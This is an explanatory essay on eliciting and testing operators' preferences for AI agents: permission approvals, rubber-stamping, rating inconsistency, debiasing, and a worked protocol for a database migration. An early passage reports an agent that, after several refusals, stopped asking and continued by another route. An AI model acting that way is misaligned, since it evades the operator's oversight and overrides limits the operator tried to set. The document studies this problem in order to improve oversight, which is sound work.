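An operator who approves an action may not have read the request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped reading under a three-hour deadline, and another stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

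Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. Another reason for caution is that testers in Anthropic's tests often approved dangerous commands.

If people approve nearly everything, each approval reveals very little about their preferences. Suppose an operator who objects to a kind of action still approves it 95% of the time, because they rarely read the request, while an operator who doesn't object approves it 99% of the time. One refusal multiplies the odds that the operator objects by five (5% divided by 1%), while one approval divides them by only 1.04 (99% divided by 95%). About 39 approvals would cancel out one refusal. It would take more if people approve out of habit, because later approvals would then add almost no information.

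Refusals can also be ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits they had tried to set. A button labeled only "deny" doesn't distinguish "don't run this command" from "don't do anything of this kind".

Approvals can also rise because an agent's work merits them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done rather than with the date, which counts against the idea that reviewers were only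 responding to better agents.

Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, mainly because comments fell most among reviewers whose approval rates rose most. But good code also needs fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality directly. Reviewers might have learned which submissions were safe to approve quickly. To separate trust from habit, researchers would need to know whether reviewers became worse at catching real faults.

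### Asking to be asked

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared what people said about permissions with what they then approved. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They then supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request.

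People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This fits Wheeler and colleagues' survey, in which respondents wanted final authority, but people rarely used that authority to stop the agent. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, users had approved 133, and the other 15 were permitted under "allow" rules.

Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. The gap doesn't prove that people failed to act on their preferences. Someone can sincerely want to decide case by case and then say yes, and some participants may have welcomed help they hadn't requested. The day was also simulated, so they had little to lose. Still, an operator who chooses "ask" keeps the decision without specifying what the answer should be. For a firm ban, such as on deleting the old database, "never" would be much clearer.

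### What a default reveals

People may leave a setting alone because they like it, don't care or don't know they can change it. Claude Code's old default pushed new users toward approving each action, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the later shift may reflect the product's design. Users may have wanted fewer approvals from the start but taken time to change the setting.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans so that new sessions would run without most approval prompts. In any comparison of behavior before and after the change, the effect of the new default could be mistaken for a change in preferences. In a hypothetical case where 15% of users always chose approvals, 25% always turned them off, and 60% kept the default, the share working without approvals would rise from 25% to 85% even though no one's preferences had changed.

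Changing a default is better evidence because it takes some effort. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, before the change, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Many people wanted fewer interruptions than the default gave them.

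Whether operators switch off approvals depends on what other options they have. Someone tired of approving dozens of harmless commands might turn off every prompt while still wanting to be asked before a deletion. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents could do or access. If the settings make such preferences hard to express, switching off approvals shows only that people preferred it to their other options.

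A company could learn more by randomly assigning new users one of the two defaults. Users who switched would reveal a preference strong enough to act on, and the difference between the groups' final settings would show how many people simply follow the default. Those people's settings are almost no evidence of what they want, so the agent would have to ask them.

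## Testing whether an elicited preference is stable and faithful

An operator's answer may depend on the form of the question, the day or whatever the operator read last. The agent can check for this by asking again. If an operator gives time 40 points on one Monday and 70 on the next, and nothing about the migration has changed, the agent shouldn't rely on either number. Other tests can catch problems that repetition misses.

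| Test | What a failure suggests | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question after a delay | The operator had no settled answer, or has changed their mind | A mistake the operator makes every time |
| Ask in equivalent words | The wording affected the answer | A bias that both wordings share |
| Change the order of options or attributes | The operator favored whatever came first or last, or wasn't reading carefully | A bias that has nothing to do with order |
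| Use another method, such as choices instead of points | At least one method distorts the answer | A bias that both methods share, or a number the operator remembers and reuses |
| Predict choices the operator has not yet made | The guidance leaves something out | Choices the operator would regret |

Only predicting the operator's later choices compares the guidance with what they do, and even that doesn't show whether they endorse it.

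### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, applied tests of this kind to people who rate AI outputs. They distinguish four kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but answers anyway. A constructed preference depends on which considerations came to mind. A measurement artifact comes from confusion or carelessness. A genuine preference reflects what the person values, even if they haven't fully worked it out. The researchers would exclude non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the form or screen the raters where they find artifacts.

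Their main measure is the share of repeated items on which a person gives the same answer:

consistency = (1/n) × Σ 1[ |r₁(x) − r₂(x)| ≤ τ ]

Here n is the number of repeated items, and r₁(x) and r₂(x) are the person's two ratings of item x. The bracket is 1 if the ratings differ by no more than τ, and 0 otherwise. On a 100-point scale, the suggested τ is 15. For a choice between two options, τ is zero, and someone who guesses will score about 0.5. The same formula can measure consistency across repetition, wording or order, depending on what changed between the two ratings. A separate measure, the correlation between a person's answers to different questions about the same value, tests whether they hold a coherent position.

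In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases where one person gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart.

| Kind of answer | Share of the 44 cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 57% | A polite reply to a greeting: 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
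| Measurement artifact | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 2% | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

These shares describe only the inconsistent ratings, and they depend on the researchers' judgment. The researchers called an answer a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it, which helps explain why every inconsistent rating of a greeting or thank-you fell into that group. The ratings also came from whole conversations, so someone who gave a greeting 10 in one and 100 in another may have been scoring more than the greeting.

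It is unclear how common such changes are. Ghafouri and colleagues report that in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges (19.9%), the same person gave the two exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. In their robustness check, which used the same similarity threshold and included 43,933 pairs, the figure was 54.9%.

Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to an AI system are. The researchers judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent, but the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

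Averages can hide this kind of instability. Two questions about finding security flaws in an app had average ratings of 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. For the reactor requests, the averages differed by 15 points, so people may have noticed a real difference that the researchers considered unimportant. Someone rewording a question for an operator could also overlook a difference that matters. Arithmetic can show that two statements of an outage risk are equivalent, but it can't check instructions such as "ask before risky steps" and "ask before steps you can't undo", which differ in meaning.

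### What filtering removes

A developer might leave out inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict (harmful or not) on 18.6% of requests and moves average ratings by about 13 points.

The 13 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The changes in verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from the whole group, panels of only the more consistent raters changed 17 verdicts, and panels of only the less consistent raters changed 11. The 18.6% may combine both counts. The simulation had no panels drawn from a random half of the raters, so it is hard to know how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

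The less consistent raters were also more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating, so filtering them out makes the dataset stricter. This would be an improvement if the lenient ratings were careless, but not if they came from people with a different view of harm.

For this analysis, being inconsistent did not mean changing an answer to the same question. The measure was

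inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

where a theme is a type of harm, such as privacy. Suppose one person rates every request about school records at around 80. Another gives 10 to a question about how a school stores grades and 90 to a request for a pupil's home address. The second person will usually count as less consistent, although they may just be paying more attention to what each request asks for.

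A retest could help settle whether the filter removes noise. Removing lenient raters would mostly remove noise if their ratings varied widely when repeated a week later, but it would remove a point of view if the ratings stayed the same. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so the dataset can't show which is true. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, which counts against the worry that filtering removes a particular social group. They leave open whether filtering produces better models.

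A company that polls its engineers about migrations could run into the same problem. If an engineer accepts outage risk at night but not during the day, their answers would look inconsistent on a form that leaves out the time of day.

### Asking the same moral question again

Better evidence comes from studies that gave people the same moral choices several times to see whether AI systems could safely learn from their answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six choices, with the patients and their features in a different order.

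The larger of their two studies analyzed 52 people. On three choices where almost everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial choices, 12% to 14% of answers went against the person's usual one. Only five people never changed an answer.

The changes do not seem to be due to haste. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair of patients, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones. They changed their answers most often when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal priority. By the same reasoning, an operator should change their answer more often between Staged and Checked, which have almost the same overall value, than between Staged and Fast.

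Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 82.7% of all possible choices on average, while models of different people agreed on 77.7%. When the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error, the models of each simulated person agreed on only 89.3%. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person could therefore come from fitting each model to 60 answers. An agent that updates its estimate of an operator's weights after every job should not assume that the operator's preferences have changed whenever the estimate changes.

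In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. These people were probably more committed than most, since 1,227 had passed the attention checks. On average, they changed their answers to repeated choices 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. AI models predicting their choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers were least stable than for those whose answers were stable.

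Some participants seemed to use fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on, while others changed more or less at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness. An observer often can't tell the two apart from the choices alone. Someone who stops considering a patient's working hours may have decided they are irrelevant or grown tired of reading about them.

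### How preferences settle

Answering questions can make a preference more stable. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested which kinds of experience have this effect. They wanted a subject people had no existing preferences about, so they used unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned toward participants' pay. The 84 students began in one of four ways: reading descriptions, hearing the noises, making easy choices where one noise was clearly better, or making hard choices with real trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 choices and rated the noises. A choice counted as a violation if the person later rated the rejected noise higher than the chosen one.

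Total violations did not differ significantly between the groups, but violations fell significantly over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had started with hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude from this trend that this group's preferences settled fastest.

People who had started with easy choices were more confident, expressing stronger preferences than those who had started with hard ones, but they were no more consistent. An operator who has only chosen between a good plan and an obviously bad one could be just as confident and still not know how many hours they would trade for a lower outage risk. Asking operators how sure they are is therefore a poor substitute for retesting their preferences.

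In another of their experiments, 39 students chose from sets of three microwave ovens 12 times and then rated all the ovens. Their choices conflicted with their ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would conflict about two-thirds of the time, so the early choices were only a little better than chance. Practice may not fully explain the improvement, because the later choices were also made closer in time to the ratings.

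A much quicker method is to show people the possible levels of each attribute before they see any options. In *Improving Preference Assessment*, Carlson and Bond (2006) gave some participants a list of these levels, such as the materials and padding that backpacks can have. They then changed something that should not have affected the choice.

| What differed between groups | Option measured | Chosen without the list | Chosen with the list |
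|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of dollar bills or of clouds | Cheaper backpack | 46.7% or 11.1% | 7.1% or 28.6% |
| Choosing which vacation to keep or which to cancel | Destination with average features | 64.2% or 44.1% | 63.6% or 60.4% |
| No decoy or a decoy hotel | Hotel the decoy favored | 55.2% or 79.2% | 82.1% or 75.0% |
| The same, but people wrote their own list | Hotel the decoy favored | 56.3% or 76.4% | 58.1% or 60.8% |

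In all four studies, the irrelevant change had a significant effect only without the list. The backpack result is the least convincing because the study had only 68 participants and the gap with the list was still more than 20 points, in the opposite direction.

In the hotel study, reading the list raised the share who chose the favored hotel from 55.2% to 82.1% even with no decoy. So the list may have protected people from the decoy while also changing what they preferred. It could have reminded them of something they cared about or pushed them toward one hotel. Carlson and Bond say they can't tell whether the preferences were better in an absolute sense, and they did not test whether the preferences lasted.

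Preferences also shift while people are making a decision. For *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues had students rate job features, such as a private office or a long commute, before they saw two job offers, just after they chose one, and again after a delay. Right after the choice, students' ratings favored the job they had chosen more than before. In the first experiment, with 28 students, the ratings had returned to about their original levels a week later. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift disappeared within about 15 minutes in three of four groups.

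The importance people gave to the features recovered less fully. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance of features on which the chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6, and was only 4.75 a week later. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that wording could account for part of the shift, because only the questions asked right after the choice named the employer.

Retesting the operator immediately after they pick Staged would make the preference look more settled than it is, because outage risk may seem especially important just after they choose the option with the least of it. Waiting a week is safer, although the choice could still somewhat affect the operator's weights.

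In 1996, Charles Plott proposed a more optimistic account, the discovered preference hypothesis, in which people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to find out what they are. The markets that reduced preference reversals fit this account, but people in them could also have become more consistent by following market prices. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested this alternative in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003) and found some evidence that people's bids moved toward the prices they had seen in earlier rounds.

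A good test would give groups of people different starting numbers and then the same practice. If people are discovering preferences they already had, the practice should remove the effect of the starting number. If they only remember and refine their first answer, each person will become more consistent but the difference between the groups will remain.

### Stable answers that mislead and changes that make sense

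An operator can give the same answer each time even if a number in the question anchored it. Suppose a form asks whether they would wait more than three hours, and they then set a limit of four. The same form would probably get the same answer a week later, either because of the anchor or because the operator remembers what they said. Their other answers may also be consistent with it, as in the experiments on coherent arbitrariness. To detect anchoring, the retest has to suggest a different number or none.

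A consistent misunderstanding is even harder to catch. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when someone else would take it to mean "emotionally supportive". This rater could pass every consistency test. Similarly, an operator might count only a complete shutdown as an outage, while the agent also counts ten minutes of slow service. The operator could give outage risk the same weight every time and still get a plan they would reject. Asking them to describe an outage would expose the misunderstanding in about a minute.

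A model can predict an operator's choices accurately and still misrepresent how the operator makes them. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, note that people comparing kidney patients often use shortcuts that a weighted sum would miss, such as considering only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. An operator might refuse any plan with an outage risk above 2% and then take the fastest of the rest. Many sets of weights would correctly predict that this operator picks Checked over Fast and Staged. But the same weights could lead the agent to accept a one-hour plan with a 2.5% risk, which the operator would refuse.

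An answer can also change for good reasons. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish preferences that settle from tastes that develop, as when someone who starts with light, sweet beer comes to like bitter beer. Neither the earlier taste nor the later one is a mistake. An operator might find six approvals reassuring during the first migration and pointless by the fifth, after watching the agent make no errors. They would fail a retest even though their later answer rested on better information.

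A third round of questions can help separate learning from noise, because an answer that changed through learning should stay changed. One question is not enough, since someone answering at random is as likely to say Staged, Checked, Checked as Staged, Checked, Staged. The same pattern across several questions would be stronger evidence, as would a reason that someone else can check, such as an outage last month that took only ten minutes to fix. An explanation alone is weaker evidence, because people can think of reasons after they answer.

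### A test plan for the migration

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items to measure one person's consistency, which is too many for a single migration. They also suggest a more practical standard of counting a difference only if it would change what the system learns. For the migration, a difference matters most if it changes which plan comes first.

This plan starts from the operator's original swing points, which put Staged first.

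| When | What the operator does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Describes what they would call an outage and an interruption | The agent was using a different meaning |
| First day | Says what outage risk would make nine hours as good as two hours with a 4% risk | An answer below about 2.3%, which would put Checked first |
| A week later, without seeing the earlier answers | Gives swing points again, with the attributes in a new order and the risks worded as chances of no outage | A different plan comes first |
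| The same day | Chooses between the plans in eight new pairs, where the weights predict a clear winner | Fewer than seven choices match the predictions |
| After the migration | Reads the guidance again and says whether they would still give it | They would not, even though the migration went as described |

Someone who chose at random would match at least seven of the eight predictions 3.5% of the time, while an operator who follows their weights in 95% of choices would do so 94% of the time. The pairs should not be close calls, because even people with settled views often change their answers to those.

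If only the order of Staged and Checked changes between versions, the agent can treat the two as tied and still rule out Fast. If Fast comes first in any version, the weights are too unreliable to use. A change that the operator can trace to a new fact is not a failure, but the new answer needs its own retest.

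## An elicitation protocol for an agent's working strategy

Testing can expose unreliable answers, but it is better to ask questions in a way that produces fewer of them. Decision analysts have designed procedures that run from the first question to a final recommendation, mostly for public policy and business, where a decision can justify long interviews. An operator handing over a database migration may have only a few minutes, so the problem is choosing which steps to keep.

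### Judging the process when there is no right answer

Gregory and colleagues, who wanted survey designers to act like architects, considered what makes one answer better than another if people have no dollar value for a lake until someone asks for one. They proposed five criteria for judging the process instead of the answer. The migration examples here are adaptations.

| Criterion | In a survey about a polluted lake | In the migration |
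|---|---|---|
| Cover every dimension of value | Scenery, wildlife and fishing jobs each get their own questions | So do outage risk, time, interruptions and cost |
| Give people few reasons to refuse | Many people won't name a price for cleaning up someone else's pollution | An operator who won't put a dollar figure on an outage can compare it with hours |
| Exclude what is irrelevant | Who caused the damage, if the law says this doesn't count | The team's annoyance with the old system's supplier |
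| Separate facts from values | Scientists estimate how many fish will die, and residents judge how bad that is | The agent estimates the outage risk, and the operator judges how much it matters |
| Ask the right question | "How valuable is this?" instead of "What would you pay?" | "How bad would an outage be for everyone who uses the database?" instead of "What would you pay to avoid one?" |

The procedure has four steps. The analyst lists everything about the problem that people value, asks for scores and weights, adds them up, and then varies the numbers to see how much the total changes. Gregory and colleagues would work closely with three to ten groups of three to seven people, chosen to cover the range of opinion, whereas a typical survey asks hundreds or thousands of people a few questions. A company whose engineers, managers and support staff disagree about outages could use small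 groups in the same way.

The analyst also checks the answers for consistency during the elicitation. Suppose an operator says the swing in outage risk is worth two and a half times the swing in time, and the swing in time is worth four times the swing in cost. The swing in outage risk should then be worth ten times the swing in cost. An operator who disagrees with that has to revise one of the earlier answers.

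When Gregory and colleagues wrote, they knew of nobody who had used this method to price environmental resources. They accepted that, like every method, it would affect the values it measured. Its advantage is that the list, scores and weights are on record, so people can see what went into the result and object to it.

Payne and colleagues' building code also describes faults that can occur while people construct a preference, and offers guidelines for reducing them. They add that the code has to suit its purpose, which may be design or prediction. An agent could need both. To design a plan, it needs weights that the operator would stand by on reflection. To predict whether the operator will approve a request at midnight, it has to allow for tiredness and haste, whose effects it would mistake for preferences if it learned its weights from midnight approvals.

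In *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, Anderson and Clemen (2013) took first steps toward applying the building code with two managers of oyster habitat. The managers first practiced on an unrelated problem, using values the researchers gave them. They then applied the method to a familiar decision, and finally to oyster habitat. Their final weights appeared free of the prominence effect, but two people are too few to tell whether the training was responsible.

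### Goals before plans

In Ralph Keeney's value-focused thinking, people work out what they want to achieve before they consider the options. People often start with the options instead. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) cites research showing that individuals and organisations often consider only one alternative to carrying on as they are.

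To find goals, Keeney suggests writing a wish list, describing what would make an option good or bad, imagining the consequences of acting, or taking someone else's point of view. An operator who thinks about the migration from the support desk's point of view might realize that an outage at 9 a.m. would be far worse than one at 3 a.m. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report one study in which value-focused thinking produced more objectives, which people also considered better suited to comparing options.

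Thinking about goals can also help people find better options. In experiments that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt review, people thought of more alternatives when they considered one objective at a time than when they saw all the objectives together or saw none. Another study found that the alternatives were better as well as more numerous.

For the migration, the agent could ask itself how to reduce outage risk, then how to save time, then how to interrupt less. Suppose this leads to a plan that moves the most heavily used records in batches and the rest all at once. It takes six hours, costs $60, needs one approval and has a 0.7% chance of an outage. With the original swing points, it scores 0.782, compared with 0.667 for Staged and 0.639 for Checked. Finding this plan would help the operator about four times as much as choosing correctly between the other two. (The rest of the example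 assumes that no such plan is feasible.)

Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, suggest that starting with goals may produce general criteria that are hard to relate to the actual options. Starting with the options gives more specific criteria, but these may not carry over to the next decision. An agent that does many jobs for one operator could record general goals once and ask about specific attributes for each job.

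### Evidence on reducing bias

Some biases are easy to correct because people recognize the mistake once they see it. For example, an operator might favor Staged because the team has already spent two days preparing for it. Pointing out that those two days are gone whichever plan they choose should be enough. Anchoring, the tendency toward equal weights, and insensitivity to ranges are harder to correct.

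Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise against eliciting weights by asking people to divide 100 points according to importance. They say most analysts use simple methods such as swing weighting and check the results against a few trade-offs. This approach seems sensible, but they acknowledge that researchers have tested few of the field's "best practices" in experiments.

Wanting a particular result can also distort people's answers. An operator who hopes to finish by lunch might give outage risk fewer points so that Fast wins, perhaps without noticing. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence that people adjust their judgments to favor an option. There is better evidence for wishful thinking about facts. For example, people often underestimate how long a software project will take, even when they gain nothing by it. One remedy is to consult people with different points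 of view, though Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2018) warn that groups can have biases of their own.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviews 100 experiments on two ways of reducing bias. Debiasing trains or prompts people to think differently, while choice architecture changes how a decision is structured or presented. Of the 100 experiments, 32 tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and six combined them. Both approaches reduced every broad type of bias in the review, but no study compared one with the other, and only two looked at group decisions.

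Some debiasing results are encouraging. Asking people to consider the opposite of their first judgment corrected anchoring in employee evaluations. A computer game that combined training with feedback reduced several biases for up to three months. In a study of choice architecture, reminding people that they might regret their choice of job reduced the influence of an irrelevant decoy.

These results apply only indirectly to elicitation, because Fasolo and colleagues left out decision analysis and any study where the best option depended on personal preference. The choice between Staged and Checked depends on the operator's preference. Choice architecture is especially hard to transfer, since it usually requires someone to know the best option in advance. Preselecting Staged on a form would assume the answer the operator is supposed to give. Prompts such as "What would make the opposite answer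 reasonable?" don't have this problem.

It can also help to ask for a preference both as a choice and as a price. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports 22 studies of everyday purchases in which context affected people's choices more than it affected the prices they named, possibly because people draw on market prices when naming their own. If so, the difference should appear only where market prices are a useful guide. An engineer may know the hourly price of a server, but an interruption has no market price.

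### How small biases build up or cancel

Most of this advice deals with one question at a time. Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin argue in *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis* that the whole sequence of steps, which they call a path, matters more. Small biases that push in the same direction can add up to a wrong decision, while larger ones that push in opposite directions may do no harm.

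Loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain, is one such bias. Morton and Fasolo describe an experiment in which people chose between a job with limited social contact and a 20-minute commute and a more sociable job with a 60-minute commute. Of those told that their current job was isolated and 10 minutes away, 70% chose the job with the shorter commute. Only 33% did so when told that their current job was very sociable and 80 minutes away. The jobs on offer were the same, but people were reluctant to give up what they already had.

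Loss aversion can determine the result of even swaps. In the earlier example, the operator revised Staged until it matched Checked on everything except outage risk. They could equally have revised Checked to match Staged, and without bias Staged would win either way. But suppose the operator gives 20% too much weight to whatever each swap makes worse:

| Plan the operator revises | Staged's final outage risk | Checked's final outage risk | Winner |
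|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, without bias | 0.83% | 1.00% | Staged |
| Staged, with bias | 0.51% | 1.00% | Staged |
| Checked, with bias | 0.50% | 0.35% | Checked |
| Both, with bias | 0.51% | 0.68% | Staged |

The biased operator demands too much in return for each loss, so a revised plan ends up looking better than it should. In the last row, the operator revises both plans to match an imaginary plan halfway between them that takes seven hours, costs $67.50 and has four interruptions. The bias then makes both plans look better by about the same amount, so the difference between them is almost exactly what it would be without bias.

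Lahtinen and colleagues tested this idea and three others on simulated decision makers whose correct choices were known. They gave 10% to 50% extra weight to the attribute they used as a measuring stick and up to 40% extra weight to losses. In half the settings, the simulated decision makers also made random errors.

The ordinary version of even swaps gave the same result as a bias-free process in 86% of cases. Adding an imaginary reference plan raised this to 92%, and also using an otherwise irrelevant attribute as the measuring stick raised it to 94%. The best method reached 98% by also comparing plans in pairs and starting again as the analyst eliminated options, but it required about twice as many swaps as the others.

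These figures depend on whether real people's biases resemble the simulated ones. Still, running so many comparisons with real decision makers would be very difficult, because they would get tired and remember their earlier answers.

Starting again can also help with swing weights. Once the operator has eliminated Fast, the remaining plans differ by four hours but only half a percentage point of outage risk. At the original exchange rates, the swing in time is now worth 23 points and the swing in outage risk 14. An operator who still gives outage risk the most points has probably either failed to adjust to the narrower range or assigned the wrong points originally.

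### Acting on imprecise answers

Even a careful procedure will leave some uncertainty, and sensitivity analysis shows whether it matters. The agent changes one number at a time, keeping the others fixed, and looks for the point where a different plan ranks first.

| Attribute | Operator's points | Checked overtakes Staged | Fast comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage risk | 100 | Below 65 | Below 59 |
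| Time | 40 | Above 48.75 | Above 122 |
| Interruptions | 30 | Below 22.5 | Above 150 |
| Cost | 10 | Above 17.8 | Above 108 |

A change of less than ten in the points for time, interruptions or cost is enough to put Checked ahead. Putting Fast first takes a much larger change. For example, raising the points for time puts Fast first only if saving seven hours matters more to the operator than the whole swing in outage risk.

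Changing one number at a time can make a result look safer than it is. Staged would still win if time had 45 points or if interruptions had 26, but Checked would win narrowly if both were true.

The operator could also give a range instead of a single number. According to Morton and Fasolo, many decision analysis tools accept ranges or simple statements about which difference is larger. Such answers can eliminate poor options, though they may not identify the best one. Suppose the operator says that time deserves between 40 and 60 points. Fast scores at least 0.13 below the best plan throughout this range, so the agent can drop it without asking more questions.

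To choose between the other two, the agent can use minimax regret. Regret here means the value the operator loses if the agent's plan turns out not to be the best one for them. For each plan x, the agent finds the largest possible regret,

R(x) = max over w of [best plan's value under w − V(x, w)]

where w is any set of weights that fits the operator's answers. It then picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

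| Plan | Regret if time deserves 40 points | Regret if time deserves 60 points | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 0.028 | 0 | **0.028** |
| Staged | 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Fast | 0.222 | 0.132 | 0.222 |

Minimax regret picks Checked, but both regrets are small. Staged has the larger regret because each hour is worth more when time deserves 60 points. If Checked is the wrong choice, the operator loses the equivalent of about 50 minutes of waiting, compared with 45 minutes if Staged is wrong. Another question about time would therefore have little value.

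The rule also depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the operator had said "40 to 58", it would have picked Staged. And because it doesn't account for how likely each weight is, it would still pick Checked for an operator who said "40 to 60, but probably close to 40", even though that operator would do better with Staged.

Imprecision would matter more if the operator were sure about time but gave outage risk a range of 50 to 100 points. The largest regret would then be 0.060 for Checked and 0.077 for Staged, and Fast could be the best plan, so the agent should ask about outage risk before it starts.

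### The steps in order

The protocol combines these methods with the findings on how people answer questions. "Tested" means experiments have measured the step's effect on people, though not on people instructing AI agents. "Borrowed" means analysts or researchers in other fields use or recommend the step. "Inferred" means the step follows from other findings but has not been tested directly. The times are rough guesses.

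| Step | Basis | Light version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set firm limits | Inferred | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| List goals, try to add more, then read a ready-made list | Tested | 2 | 10 |
| Ask why each goal matters, and remove duplicates and proxies | Borrowed | – | 5 |
| Look for new plans, one goal at a time | Tested | – | 10 |
| Practice on a familiar decision | Tested on two people | – | 10 |
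| Read the range of each attribute before seeing any plans | Tested | 1 | 2 |
| Give swing points, with ranges where unsure | Swing points tested, ranges borrowed | 2 | 8 |
| Check the points against trade-offs, starting from different plans | Borrowed | – | 10 |
| Answer the agent's questions about doubts that could change the plan | Borrowed | 1 | 5 |
| Read and correct the guidance | Inferred | 1 | 5 |
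| Answer key questions again a week later, and review the guidance after the migration | Borrowed | – | 15 |
| Total | | 8 minutes | 85 minutes |

Firm limits come first because weights can't express them, and because they may rule out a plan before the operator spends time comparing it. Bond and colleagues note that decision makers tend to focus on whatever is most prominent, so the operator lists their own goals before seeing a ready-made list that could influence them. The operator also gives weights before seeing any plans, which makes it harder to adjust the weights to suit a favorite.

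The light version keeps the steps that seem most likely to prevent a serious mistake. It would reveal a ban on deleting the old database, a forgotten goal or a badly misjudged range, but not an answer that changes from week to week. Eight minutes is about as long as the interviews in *Project Deal* and about half as long as the reflective conversations Blair and colleagues studied.

For a single routine migration, the full version is hard to justify. It takes 77 more minutes of the operator's attention, while a wrong choice between Staged and Checked is less bad for them than an hour of waiting. Over 50 similar migrations, the extra time comes to about a minute and a half each, which is much easier to justify. The full version could also be worthwhile for a single job if an outage would be very harmful or if the search for new plans is likely to succeed.

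None of the studies behind these steps tested the full protocol with operators of AI agents. The steps might work less well together than separately. For example, an operator who has spent half an hour on goals and practice may rush the trade-offs. A good test would randomly assign operators to write ordinary instructions, use the light version or use the full one. After seeing the agent's work, each operator would say whether they'd give the same guidance again.

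### What the migration agent receives

The operator in this example gave time 40 to 60 points and kept the other points the same. They also said that nobody may delete the old database until the database lead has checked the new one. The agent's guidance could read:

| Part | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Plan | Use Checked. Staged is almost as good, so switch to it if Checked becomes impractical. |
| Firm limits | Never delete the old database until the database lead has checked the new one. Never start a plan with an estimated outage risk above 4%. No saving justifies an exception. |
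| Trade-off rates | To save an hour, accept up to 0.2 percentage points of extra outage risk. Refuse more than 0.3. Treat anything in between as a tie. |
| | To avoid one interruption, accept up to 0.175 points of extra risk. To save $10, accept up to 0.05. |
| | Use these rates only for plans that take 2 to 9 hours, cost $20 to $90 and need no more than six interruptions. |
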